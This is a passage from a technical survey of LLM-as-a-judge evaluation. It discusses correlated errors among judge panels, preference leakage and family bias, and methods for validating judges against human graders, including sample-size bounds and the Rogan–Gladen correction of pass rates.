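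Some of the 9.1% may come from debatable labels, because a third of the items were chosen from those on which people disagreed most. But the nine judges were also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, whose paired responses have fixed right answers. Kohli also found that differences in difficulty explained just 6.8% of the shortfall from independent voting. This is weak evidence against the subtle-error explanation above, because he measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and models may find different things hard.

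Running the same judge several times gives even less new information. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took repeated votes from single judges on a set of deliberately misleading pairs. The errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Mixed panels also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent. The correlation between repeated votes fits the small gain ProofGrader got from running o3 five times instead of once.

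#### Judges with a marking scheme

A marking scheme might make judges' errors less alike by giving each judge specific things to check. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave every judge the same criteria and tested them on work that included chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies. They compared ordinary judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Judges with such different designs might be expected to make different mistakes.

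Three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judged the items behind the 84 most confident errors that a decision model called Jev made on criteria with graded levels. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, where independent errors would give 50.3%. That baseline is high because it allows for how often each judge gives that wrong answer on similar items, so a general tendency to be strict can't explain the difference. More reasoning effort or more expensive models from the same developers changed the 96.0% by less than two points. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the rate was 86.5%, compared with 47.9% expected from independent errors.

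In many of these cases, it is unclear whether Jev or the human label was wrong. On the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The sample is also extreme by design. Across all of Jev's errors on graded criteria, though, the judges still repeated the error more often than the baseline, by 19 to 34 points on six of the seven sets and by 9 points on the other. Pooling the verdicts was not reliably more accurate than using the most accurate judge alone in any condition.

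None of these experiments used long reasoning traces or proofs. In QEDBench, however, nearly every judge passed the proofs that relied on an invented fact about polynomials, so a vote among those judges would have passed them too.

### Judges related to the model they grade

A judge can also fail to be independent of the model it grades. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to knowledge and reasoning questions without giving the judges an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%.

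#### Preference leakage

Training data is one source of such similarity. Developers often train a model on text written by a stronger one. If the stronger model then serves as the judge, it may favour features of its own writing that the new model has picked up. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its name. A rule against self-grading doesn't prevent it, because the judge is grading another model's output.

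Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller model, a "student", on each set of answers. The three large models judged the students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student, it was 23.6%, about what we would get if each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 38%.

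The score fell as the relationship became more distant.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

However, the score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama (−0.1% and 1.7% for two students). Because the score only compares the two judges, this could mean either that neither judge favoured its student or that both had the same preference for both students' style.

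The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' text, so recognition doesn't seem to explain why they favour it. Style is a likelier cause, because the score for GPT-4o's and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths, and lower on objective criteria such as completeness than on subjective ones such as fairness. It may therefore matter less when a judge checks whether a proof is valid and complete than when it rates how well the proof is written.

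#### Family preference in panels

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 open-ended prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues measured a judge's preference for its own family by taking one family's answers at a time and comparing that family's judge with the other three. Qwen's answers won 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, and Yi's won 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, so the preference was 7.6 points in both cases. It was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families mostly measured quality,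 because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen by 16 points and the Yi judge didn't favour Yi at all.

Judges predicted text from their own model family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced their estimated preference for that text by 61%. This fits the perplexity explanation of self-preference but doesn't prove it.

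When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel with judges from all four families. Not all of this difference is due to family preference, because removing one family's judge from the balanced panel was enough to change 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes. The judges were also unreliable in general, since swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. The models are also old, and the prompts didn't test maths or code.

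#### Character

Developers also train models to have a particular character, which could affect how they grade. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) asked models with different trained characters to score the same stories. The judge's character shifted the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family. Judges were no better at recognising a writer's character when the writer came from their own model family.

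Two judges on a panel can give different scores without being independent checks. If one judge's character is harsher than the other's, their scores will differ even though both notice the same faults. Stories leave much more room for taste than proofs, so character may have less effect on a verdict about whether a step is valid.

### What panels are good for

The case for panels rests partly on a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues. According to Kohli, it found that panels of smaller, diverse models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. On Kohli's own three sets of sentence pairs, however, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 points on one, 6.5 on another, and roughly tied with it on the third. He explains the difference by noting that the earlier study compared panels with the average judge, while he compared them with the best one.

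But finding the best judge requires human labels. Without them, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid relying on an unusually bad judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that bias in ratings of sentiment and toxicity fell steadily as panels grew from one judge to five, with the largest drop from one to two. Panels did even better when their members also differed in other settings.

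A vote also evens out differences in strictness. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) takes the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini was the strictest and disagreed with Claude on 22.1% of verdicts, so a score from either alone would have depended on which was chosen. Agreement between pairs of judges (kappas of 0.58 to 0.77) was too low to treat them as interchangeable, and it doesn't show whether the majority is right.

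When all the judges are lenient, the voting rule has to change. Jain and colleagues used 14 judges to check feedback on students' programs. They proposed a "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least four judges vote "invalid". It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. They chose the threshold of four using human labels, so another task might need a different one.

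Most of this gain comes from stricter grading, not from combining what different judges noticed. The 14-judge panel with the veto has a sensitivity $d'$ of about 1.2, compared with 1.1 for the typical single judge described earlier. Fourteen such judges would reach about 2.9 under the same rule if their errors were independent.

The majority result also suggests shared errors. If each judge independently caught a quarter of the invalid items, at least half the panel would flag only about 4% of them. The majority caught 19.2%, presumably because some faults were obvious to most of the judges and others to almost none.

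The veto may still be worthwhile if people review whatever it flags. If 1,000 items had the same share of invalid feedback as in Jain and colleagues' study, the veto would flag about 65, of which 23 would be invalid and 42 valid. It would miss another 53 invalid items.

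## Checking the judge against people

Jain and colleagues could choose a veto of four votes only because experts had already labelled the feedback. Measuring any judge's errors requires such labels. They usually come from a human meta-evaluation, in which qualified people grade some of the same traces as the judge. Comparing the two sets of verdicts shows how far to trust the judge.

### Running the comparison

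The basic procedure has six steps.

1. Decide what the verdict is about (the answer, the steps, the completeness of the argument or its faithfulness) and what counts as a pass.
2. Choose traces from several models and levels of difficulty, including some that the judge passed and some that it failed.
3. Have at least two qualified people grade each trace independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model that wrote the trace.
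4. Record how often the graders agree, then settle their disagreements by discussion or with a third grader.
5. Adjust the judge's prompt on one part of the sample, then test the final version on the other part.
6. Report both the false-pass rate and the false-fail rate, with the number of traces behind each.

Choosing traces by the judge's verdict (step 2) distorts the error rates unless someone corrects for it. The example judge from the first section passed 806 of 1,000 traces, of which 120 were flawed, and failed 194, of which 180 were flawed. If we draw 100 traces from each group, we should find about 15 flawed ones among the passes and 93 among the fails. That looks like a false-pass rate of 15/108, or 14%, when the true rate is 40%. To correct this, we count each sampled pass as 8.06 traces and each sampled fail as 1.94:

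$$\frac{15 \times 8.06}{15 \times 8.06 + 93 \times 1.94} \approx 0.40$$

Human graders shouldn't see the judge's verdict (step 3) because it can sway them. GPT-4's verdicts swayed some people in the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench.

The two parts of the sample in step 5 shouldn't share any problems. Otherwise the prompt may do well on the test part only because someone tuned it to the typical mistakes on those problems. The test part also stops being a fair test once someone changes the prompt in response to its results.

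Both error rates matter (step 6) because a judge can catch every bad output and still be useless if it also flags too many good ones. MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses judges to flag unsafe or poor responses. Russell (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, reports that at first only 0.6% of the flags were correct. Even a low false-fail rate can cause this when real failures are rare. If one response in 10,000 is bad and the judge catches it but also flags 1.6% of the good ones, it raises about 160 false alarms for each real failure.

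The company made its marking schemes more lenient, chose a model separately for each check, and flagged a response only when repeated runs of the judge all failed it. After these changes, 49% of flags were correct, and all 21 deployed judges still caught every case in a test set of egregious failures. But the test cases were synthetic and included only egregious failures, so the judges may now miss more moderate ones.

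### Two checks on about 100 traces

Many papers check their judge on about 100 traces, with varying care. In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used a judge to label behaviours in 250,976 traces from questions that test for social bias. These behaviours include overthinking and making unsupported assumptions about a social group.

Two of the researchers began the validation with a pilot, labelling the same 12 traces. They agreed well on assumptions about groups (a kappa of 0.80) but no better than chance on whether the model was reflecting on the intent of the question (0.00). After they rewrote the definitions, their agreement on the same traces rose to between 0.82 and 1.00. Some of that improvement may not carry over to other traces, because the changes were based on these 12.

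The two annotators then independently labelled 100 traces. Four-fifths of the sampling weight went to traces with wrong answers, so that behaviours linked to errors would be common enough to study. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with the human labels well on one behaviour (kappa 0.84), fairly well on three (0.64 to 0.65) and less well on two (0.46 and 0.30). The researchers dropped two other labels because the judge's kappa was below 0.3. On one of these, which marked reasoning left unresolved, the judge had 77% accuracy but a kappa of 0.07, so accuracy alone would have made the label look usable.

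This validation is better than most of its size, but it has weaknesses. The paper gives 21 traces for choosing the judge and prompt and 86 for the final test, which makes 107 rather than 100. The table of final results covers all the traces, including those used to choose the prompt. It gives accuracy, kappa and F1, none of which changes if we swap the number of false alarms with the number of misses, so readers can't tell from these figures whether the judge applies a label too freely. This matters because only 9.6% of the answers from the two Qwen3 models were wrong, a far smaller share than in the sample. If a behaviour is rarer across all the answers than in the sample, a larger share of the judge's labels for it will be false alarms.

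Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, report a more limited check with much better results. Their judge, Llama 3.3 70B, read responses to maths problems, some of them unsolvable, and decided whether the model had tried to solve the problem or had concluded that it had no solution. Two of the authors labelled 100 randomly chosen traces. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.94 between each of them and the judge, and 0.96 between the two of them.

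The task is easy because the judge doesn't need to check any maths, so a short validation is more defensible here than it would be for proofs. But the traces came from seven models, and about 14 traces per model is too few to reveal a problem with one model's style. The paper also defines the label inconsistently. In the text, the label is based on the dominant behaviour throughout the trace, but in the prompt it is based on the solver's final position. A trace that works on a problem for three pages and then declares it unsolvable would get different labels under the two definitions. Kappa can't reveal this mismatch because the human annotators used the same prompt.

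### How many traces are enough

A sample of 100 traces may contain very few flawed ones, and only those tell us about false passes. Suppose ten of the 100 are flawed and the judge catches all ten. If its true false-pass rate were $p$, it would do this with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. The highest rate that we can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

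So a judge that makes no mistakes on this sample could still pass about a quarter of flawed traces. The table shows how the bound shrinks as the sample includes more flawed traces, and how large the whole sample must be if 10% of traces are flawed.

| Flawed traces, all caught | False-pass rate could still be | Traces to grade if 10% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 100 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 300 |
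| 60 | 4.9% | 600 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3,000 |

When a judge misses some of the errors in a small sample, its true false-pass rate could be far higher or lower than the observed rate. If it passes 4 of 10 flawed traces, the 95% interval for its false-pass rate runs from about 12% to 74%. If it passes 40 of 100, the interval is about 30% to 50%.

Several traces of the same problem also carry less information than the same number of traces of different problems, because models often make the same mistake on a problem and the judge may miss it each time. The formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges works here too. With 100 flawed traces from 20 problems, five for each, and a correlation of 0.3 between the judge's errors on the same problem, the effective sample is

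$$\frac{100}{1 + 4 \times 0.3} \approx 45$$

A small sample can be enough to show that a judge is too lenient. If a judge passes seven of ten flawed traces, its true false-pass rate is almost certainly above a third, which is too high for most uses. Showing that a judge is good takes many more traces, including enough flawed ones. Oversampling traces that the judge rejected, or that come from weaker models, finds flawed traces with the least labeling, provided the results are then reweighted to correct for the oversampling.

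### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it repeats its verdicts and valid if it measures what we want to measure. A judge that always prefers the first of two answers is perfectly reliable on a fixed set of pairs, but its verdicts don't depend on the quality of the answers.

Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in two of the 21 judges they tested. Across repeated runs, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for agreement with itself and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the share of wins going to the answer in the first slot was 19 points from 50% for Qwen and 12.5 points for Gemini. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so high repeatability was expected, and it isn't evidence of accuracy. Qwen's kappa was only 0.29 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers.

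The ranking of the judges also depended on the benchmark. Norman and colleagues report a largest shift of 14 places, but their printed kappas imply 15 for Llama 3.3 70B, which is 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 moved the other way, from 17th to 5th. The rankings differ partly because the 21 judges' kappas are so close on MT-Bench, between 0.38 and 0.51, that a difference of 0.01 can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. The two benchmarks also measure different things, since MT-Bench records which chat answer people prefer. Someone choosing a judge for proofs should give JudgeBench more weight, but it can't replace a check on the proofs themselves. The researchers also switched off the reasoning phase in models that have one, so the order might change with reasoning on.

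#### Judges that agree with one another

Agreement between judge models is also a form of reliability. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) compared it with agreement between people. GPT-5.4 wrote legal assessments of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, using three prompts. Three senior law students and three judge models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) graded the assessments, with the students covering 22 cases. They scored from 1 to 5 how fully GPT-5.4 had covered each of the four steps in the court's usual reasoning, compared with the court's own judgment.

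Raina and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but also works for more than two graders and for ordered scores. Alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The researchers conclude that the judges share a pattern that differs from human judgement.

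The 0.09 needs some explanation, because the students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time. Most of their scores were 4 or 5, so chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and alpha gives little credit for it. But a low alpha also means that the students' scores contain little shared information about which assessment is better, and this limits how well any judge could match them. If we treat alpha as the reliability $r$ of a single grader, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of three:

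$$r_3 = \frac{3r}{1 + 2r} = \frac{0.27}{1.18} \approx 0.23$$

Even a judge that measured quality perfectly would have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.23} \approx 0.48$ with such an average. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is much closer to that ceiling than to 1. This rough estimate suggests that the low correlations reflect noisy human scores as well as poor judges.

The contrast between judges and people also doesn't hold for conciseness, where alpha was 0.08 among the judges and 0.11 among the students. There is better evidence that they found fault in different places. The students thought GPT-5.4 was weakest on the last step, whether the restriction on speech was necessary in a democratic society. For two of the three prompts, the judges gave their lowest scores to the step before it, whether the restriction had a legitimate aim. But judges and students ranked the three prompts in the same order,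 so the judges could have picked the best prompt even though their scores for single assessments were a poor guide to what the students would say.

### Whether the judge notices the change that matters

Most tests of judges change something irrelevant, such as the order or length of the answers, and check that the verdict stays the same. A judge that always returns the same verdict would pass all of them. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) add the opposite test, which is to make a small change that should alter the verdict and see whether it does. For a judge $J$, a trace or claim $x$ and an edited version $x'$, they measure

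$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(x') \mid \text{harmless edit}\big), \qquad R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(x') \mid \text{edit that changes the right verdict}\big)$$

A good judge has a high $R$ and a high $S$. The two can vary independently, and $R$ alone means little, because a judge that changes its verdict at random after any edit can also have a high $R$.

Seven judges decided whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits widened what a claim covered, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim sound more certain without changing what it covered, for example by deleting "may". Three people labelled all 478 edited pairs, and an edit counted only if most of them agreed that it had the intended effect. To turn the judges' scores into verdicts, the researchers chose cut-offs that kept at least 90% of verdicts the same after harmless edits.

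| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the claim to another domain | Yes | 44.5% |
| Strengthen a quantifier | Yes | 44.5% |
| Delete the conditions of the result | Yes | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Change the register | No | 5.3% |
| Change the format | No | 2.9% |

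On average, the judges kept 94.5% of the verdicts they should have kept, but changed only 31.9% of those they should have changed. All seven judges detected wider coverage more often than greater certainty.

The low second figure partly reflects the cut-off. A judge's score might drop after a bad edit without crossing it, and a less strict stability requirement would let more verdicts change. Mittal and Arike's judges, described earlier, showed the opposite pattern, flagging most of the altered traces but also many intact ones. One kind of test alone would not make either result clear.

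This method is easy to adapt to proofs. Someone could take a sound proof, reword a paragraph in one copy without changing the argument, and in a second copy replace "for every $n$" with "for some $n$" in a step that needs the stronger claim. Planting errors takes little effort and gives more flawed traces than a random sample would contain, although planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

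People still need to confirm what each edit does. Chen and colleagues intended some edits as harmless padding, but phrases such as "as is well known" added a claim that the evidence didn't support. After a filter removed such phrases, annotators still disagreed about whether a more precise description changes what a sentence claims. The researchers excluded both types of edit that lengthened sentences.

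#### Labels that a judge can match without reading

A judge can also score well against human labels for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues tested simple rules based only on surface features on five public sets of labels. The rules matched 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter response is right for 59.7% of the pairs, because the benchmark's designers limited the length of the preferred responses.

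If the sound proofs in a sample are mostly short, for example because they come from one concise model, a judge that prefers short proofs will look accurate. Anyone running a meta-evaluation can check for this by measuring how well proof length alone predicts the human labels.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, suggest a check that needs no human labels. It measures how well a judge's scores on the separate criteria explain its overall verdict. If a judge gives full marks for every step and then fails the proof, something outside the marking scheme influenced the verdict. A judge that passes this check follows its scheme consistently, but its scores on the criteria could still be wrong.

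#### Published checklists

Based on their results, Norman and colleagues propose a short protocol: reporting kappa, swapping the order of the answers, repeating each judgment at least three times, using at least two benchmarks, and checking any very consistent judge for position bias. Because these checks use existing labels, they require no new labeling, but they also provide little evidence of how well a judge will do on someone's own traces.

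*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes three recommendations that Google issued in October 2026. Google recommends having a judge score the same output several times, since widely varying scores suggest that the marking scheme is ambiguous. It also recommends comparing the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most outputs are good. Finally, it recommends using several judges, either by giving each one a single criterion or by having at least two models grade the same output.

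The second part is the most important of the three. Google suggests that consensus between models can help teams notice, without immediate human review, when scoring gets worse. This works if one judge changes and the others don't, but consensus would hide errors the judges share, like those of Kohli's panel.

### Whether people are the right standard

All these comparisons treat the human verdict as the truth, but people make mistakes too. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how many. For the paper, 13 people graded 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 competition problems. All 13 had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it.

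The graders saw the problem, an official solution if there was one, and the proof without its author's name. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and explained why. They could also decline to grade a proof or mark their verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs. In a pilot, four experienced graders graded about 300 proofs. About 35% of these had two graders, and the team used the disagreements to clarify which small omissions were acceptable. Over the whole project, about 10% of the proofs had two graders.

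The procedure departed from blind grading after several hundred proofs, when Dekoninck and colleagues began showing graders a list of possible problems written by o4-mini, without a verdict. Graders said the list made them faster and more accurate. The team found no significant difference in o4-mini's agreement with the graders before and after the change, so a large influence on the grades is unlikely, but the comparison could miss a small one.

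#### How accurate the graders were

When two people graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

This gives each grader an error rate of about 5%. The researchers report that most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error. If that was the cause of every disagreement, each grader would have passed about 8% of the flawed proofs, given that 43% of the proofs were marked correct. The true rate could be higher, because graders probably overlook the same subtle errors, and grading a proof twice can't reveal an error that both graders miss.

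The table shows how often judges agreed with the human labels on a test set of 292 proofs.

| Grader | One verdict | Majority of five verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| A second person | 90.4% | – |

Dekoninck and colleagues call the best judges human-level on this task. The comparison is fair in that both figures measure agreement with a human grader. If human labels are wrong 5% of the time at random, GPT-5's 89.3% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 94%, close to a person's 95%. But the human figure comes from all the proofs that two people graded, rather than the 292 in the test. Because the test is so small, GPT-5's figure could also be off by three or four points.

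Only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a judge that failed everything would score 64%, better than GPT-4.1. The accuracy figures don't separate false passes from false fails, but they limit how common each can be. GPT-5 disagreed with the labels on about 31 proofs. Even if all of these were false passes, its false-pass rate would be about 17%, well below the best judge's 38% on the university proofs in QEDBench. The test problems were mostly from high-school competitions, and the researchers put a lot of work into the prompts, so either could explain part of the gap.

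Three of the four judges in the corpus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3, were least accurate when grading their own proofs. o3's accuracy was 76.9% on its own proofs and 84.8% to 87.8% on those of the other three models. The fourth judge, Qwen3-235B, was most accurate on its own. The groups of proofs were small, and the figures don't show whether the judges graded their own proofs too generously or made other mistakes.

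#### When the human solution is wrong

Reference solutions written by people can contain mistakes too. Suppose an expert drops a factor of 2 in the solution to a physics problem, and a model gets the right answer. A judge that uses this solution as its reference will probably mark the model's answer wrong. If the human graders rely on the same solution, a meta-evaluation will count the judge's mistake as agreement with them.

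As models improve, more of the disagreements between judges and people may be human mistakes, so it makes sense to have someone re-examine each disagreement with both explanations in front of them. But re-examining only the disagreements overstates the judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge and the human labels disagree on 10 of 100 traces, and a second look shows that the judge was right on four of them. Its accuracy now appears to be 94%. If the judge and the human labels were both wrong on five of the 90 traces they agreed on, its accuracy is really 89%. To estimate the number of shared mistakes, someone has to re-examine a random sample of the agreements too.

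Even a careful second look may miss something, so a formal check is worth having where possible. A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step by computer, can confirm a proof that someone has translated into its language. But it doesn't test whether the informal proof explains enough for a reader, and the translation might fix a gap in the original.

#### The alternative annotator test

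When human graders disagree, it's unreasonable to expect a judge to match any one of them perfectly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead tests whether the judge could replace one of them. The test needs at least three people who grade the same items.

It leaves out one person at a time. For each item, it compares how closely the judge and that person match the remaining graders. Let $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ be the share of items on which the judge matches them at least as well as the person does, and $\rho_{\text{person}}$ the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both. The judge wins against that person if a statistical test shows that

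$$\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert graders and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the human graders.

Suppose we compare the judge and one human grader with the other graders on 100 traces. The judge matches the others better on 10 traces, the human grader does better on 18, and they tie on 72. Ties count for both, so $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ is 0.82 and $\rho_{\text{person}}$ is 0.90. The judge wins comfortably with an allowance of 0.2. It doesn't win with an allowance of 0.1, because the gap of 0.08 is too close to that limit for a sample of 100 to settle. The result can therefore depend on the allowance someone chooses.

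For grading reasoning, the larger problem is that the test doesn't separate false passes from false fails. If 10 of 100 traces are flawed and the human graders are right about all 100, a judge that passes everything ties with each person on the 90 sound traces and loses on the 10 flawed ones. The judge does at least as well as each person on 0.90 of the traces, and each person does at least as well as the judge on 1.00. An allowance of 0.2 more than covers that gap, so the judge wins against every grader despite passing every flawed trace. Running the test separately on the traces that most people failed would prevent this.

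The test is also easier to pass when people agree less with one another. Law students with an alpha of 0.09 would make it very easy to pass, and passing would show only that the judge is no worse than one of them.

#### More than one defensible grade

People can disagree about a grade without either being mistaken. Most disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus arose because someone overlooked an error, so a second look could settle them. In Chen and colleagues' study, though, the annotators who disagreed about more precise descriptions had no instructions on which answer was right. Similarly, when a proof leaves out a routine step, one expert may accept the gap and another may not, and both can defend their verdict.

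Guerdan and colleagues propose that graders list every grade they consider reasonable instead of choosing one (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, 2025). They found that making graders choose one grade can lead people to select a considerably worse judge.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 proofs are borderline, and the human graders fail all 20 because they fail anything doubtful. Judge A passes the borderline proofs and grades the other 80 correctly. Judge B fails the borderline proofs, like the graders, but gets 10 of the other 80 wrong. If each proof has a single human grade, A agrees with the graders on 80% of the proofs and B on 90%. If the graders had recorded that either verdict was reasonable for the borderline proofs, A would have scored 100% and B 90%.

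However, this approach lets a judge pass every borderline proof and still get full marks. A developer who wants doubtful proofs to fail, as they might when training a model, should put that rule in the marking scheme. Fail is then the only right grade for the 20 proofs.

When a grading scheme doesn't settle whether an answer passes, it is more honest to report a range than a single score. In the second round of First Proof, a test on research-level mathematics, paid experts met for two days to grade the models' proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, much as a journal accepts a paper with minor revisions. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, some proofs were borderline, so the best system's result was six or seven out of ten.

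## Correcting a score for the judge's known errors

If 90% of a judge's verdicts are right, its pass rate can still be ten points too high or too low. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) point out in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that two models would then have to differ by more than 20 points before the judge was certain to rank them correctly.

Comparing the judge's verdicts with a sample of human verdicts shows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, and those rates can be used to correct the pass rate. The correction applies only to the score for the whole set and doesn't show which verdicts were wrong.

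### Working backwards from the error rates

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. Let $\theta$ be the true share of sound traces, $q_1$ the share of sound traces that the judge passes, and $q_0$ the share of flawed traces that it fails. The false-fail rate is then $1 - q_1$ and the false-pass rate is $1 - q_0$. The judge's pass rate $p$ combines correct passes and false passes:

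$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + \theta\,(q_0+q_1-1)$$

If every trace were flawed, the judge would still pass a share $1 - q_0$ of them. As the share of sound traces grows, the pass rate rises from there in a straight line. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

The example judge from the first section passed 80.6% of its 1,000 traces, with a false-pass rate of 40% and a false-fail rate of 2%. The correction recovers the true share:

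$$\frac{0.806+0.60-1}{0.98+0.60-1} = \frac{0.406}{0.58} = 0.70$$

The correction also works on the harder set, where the same judge passed 57.4% of the traces. It gives 0.174/0.58, or 30%, which is the true share.

The correction can also raise a score. If more than about 95% of the traces were sound, even this lenient judge's raw pass rate would be too low.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

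In practice nobody knows the two error rates exactly. Suppose people grade another 100 traces from the same source and find that 30 are flawed and 70 are sound. If the judge passed 12 of the flawed traces and failed one of the sound ones, its measured error rates are 40% and 1.4%, and the corrected score is 69.3%.

With $n$ traces graded by the judge alone, and $m_0$ flawed and $m_1$ sound traces in the human-graded sample, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

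$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The three terms in the numerator come from the limited number of judged traces and the uncertainty in the false-pass and false-fail rates. Lee and colleagues build a 95% confidence interval from this formula, with slight adjustments for small samples. In the example, the interval runs from 58% to 80%. Most of that width comes from having only 30 flawed traces, so running the judge on a million more traces would narrow the interval by only about two points.

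An interval based on the raw pass rate looks much more precise, at 78% to 83%, but it does not contain the true value of 70%. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of a judge with a false-pass rate of 30% and a false-fail rate of 10%. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few accuracies where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

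They also show how to divide a fixed number of human labels between sound and flawed traces to get the narrowest interval. For the example judge, about half the labels should go to flawed traces, compared with 30% in a random sample. This mostly helps teams that already have a labelled collection, because they need to know which traces are flawed before choosing them.

#### When the denominator is close to zero

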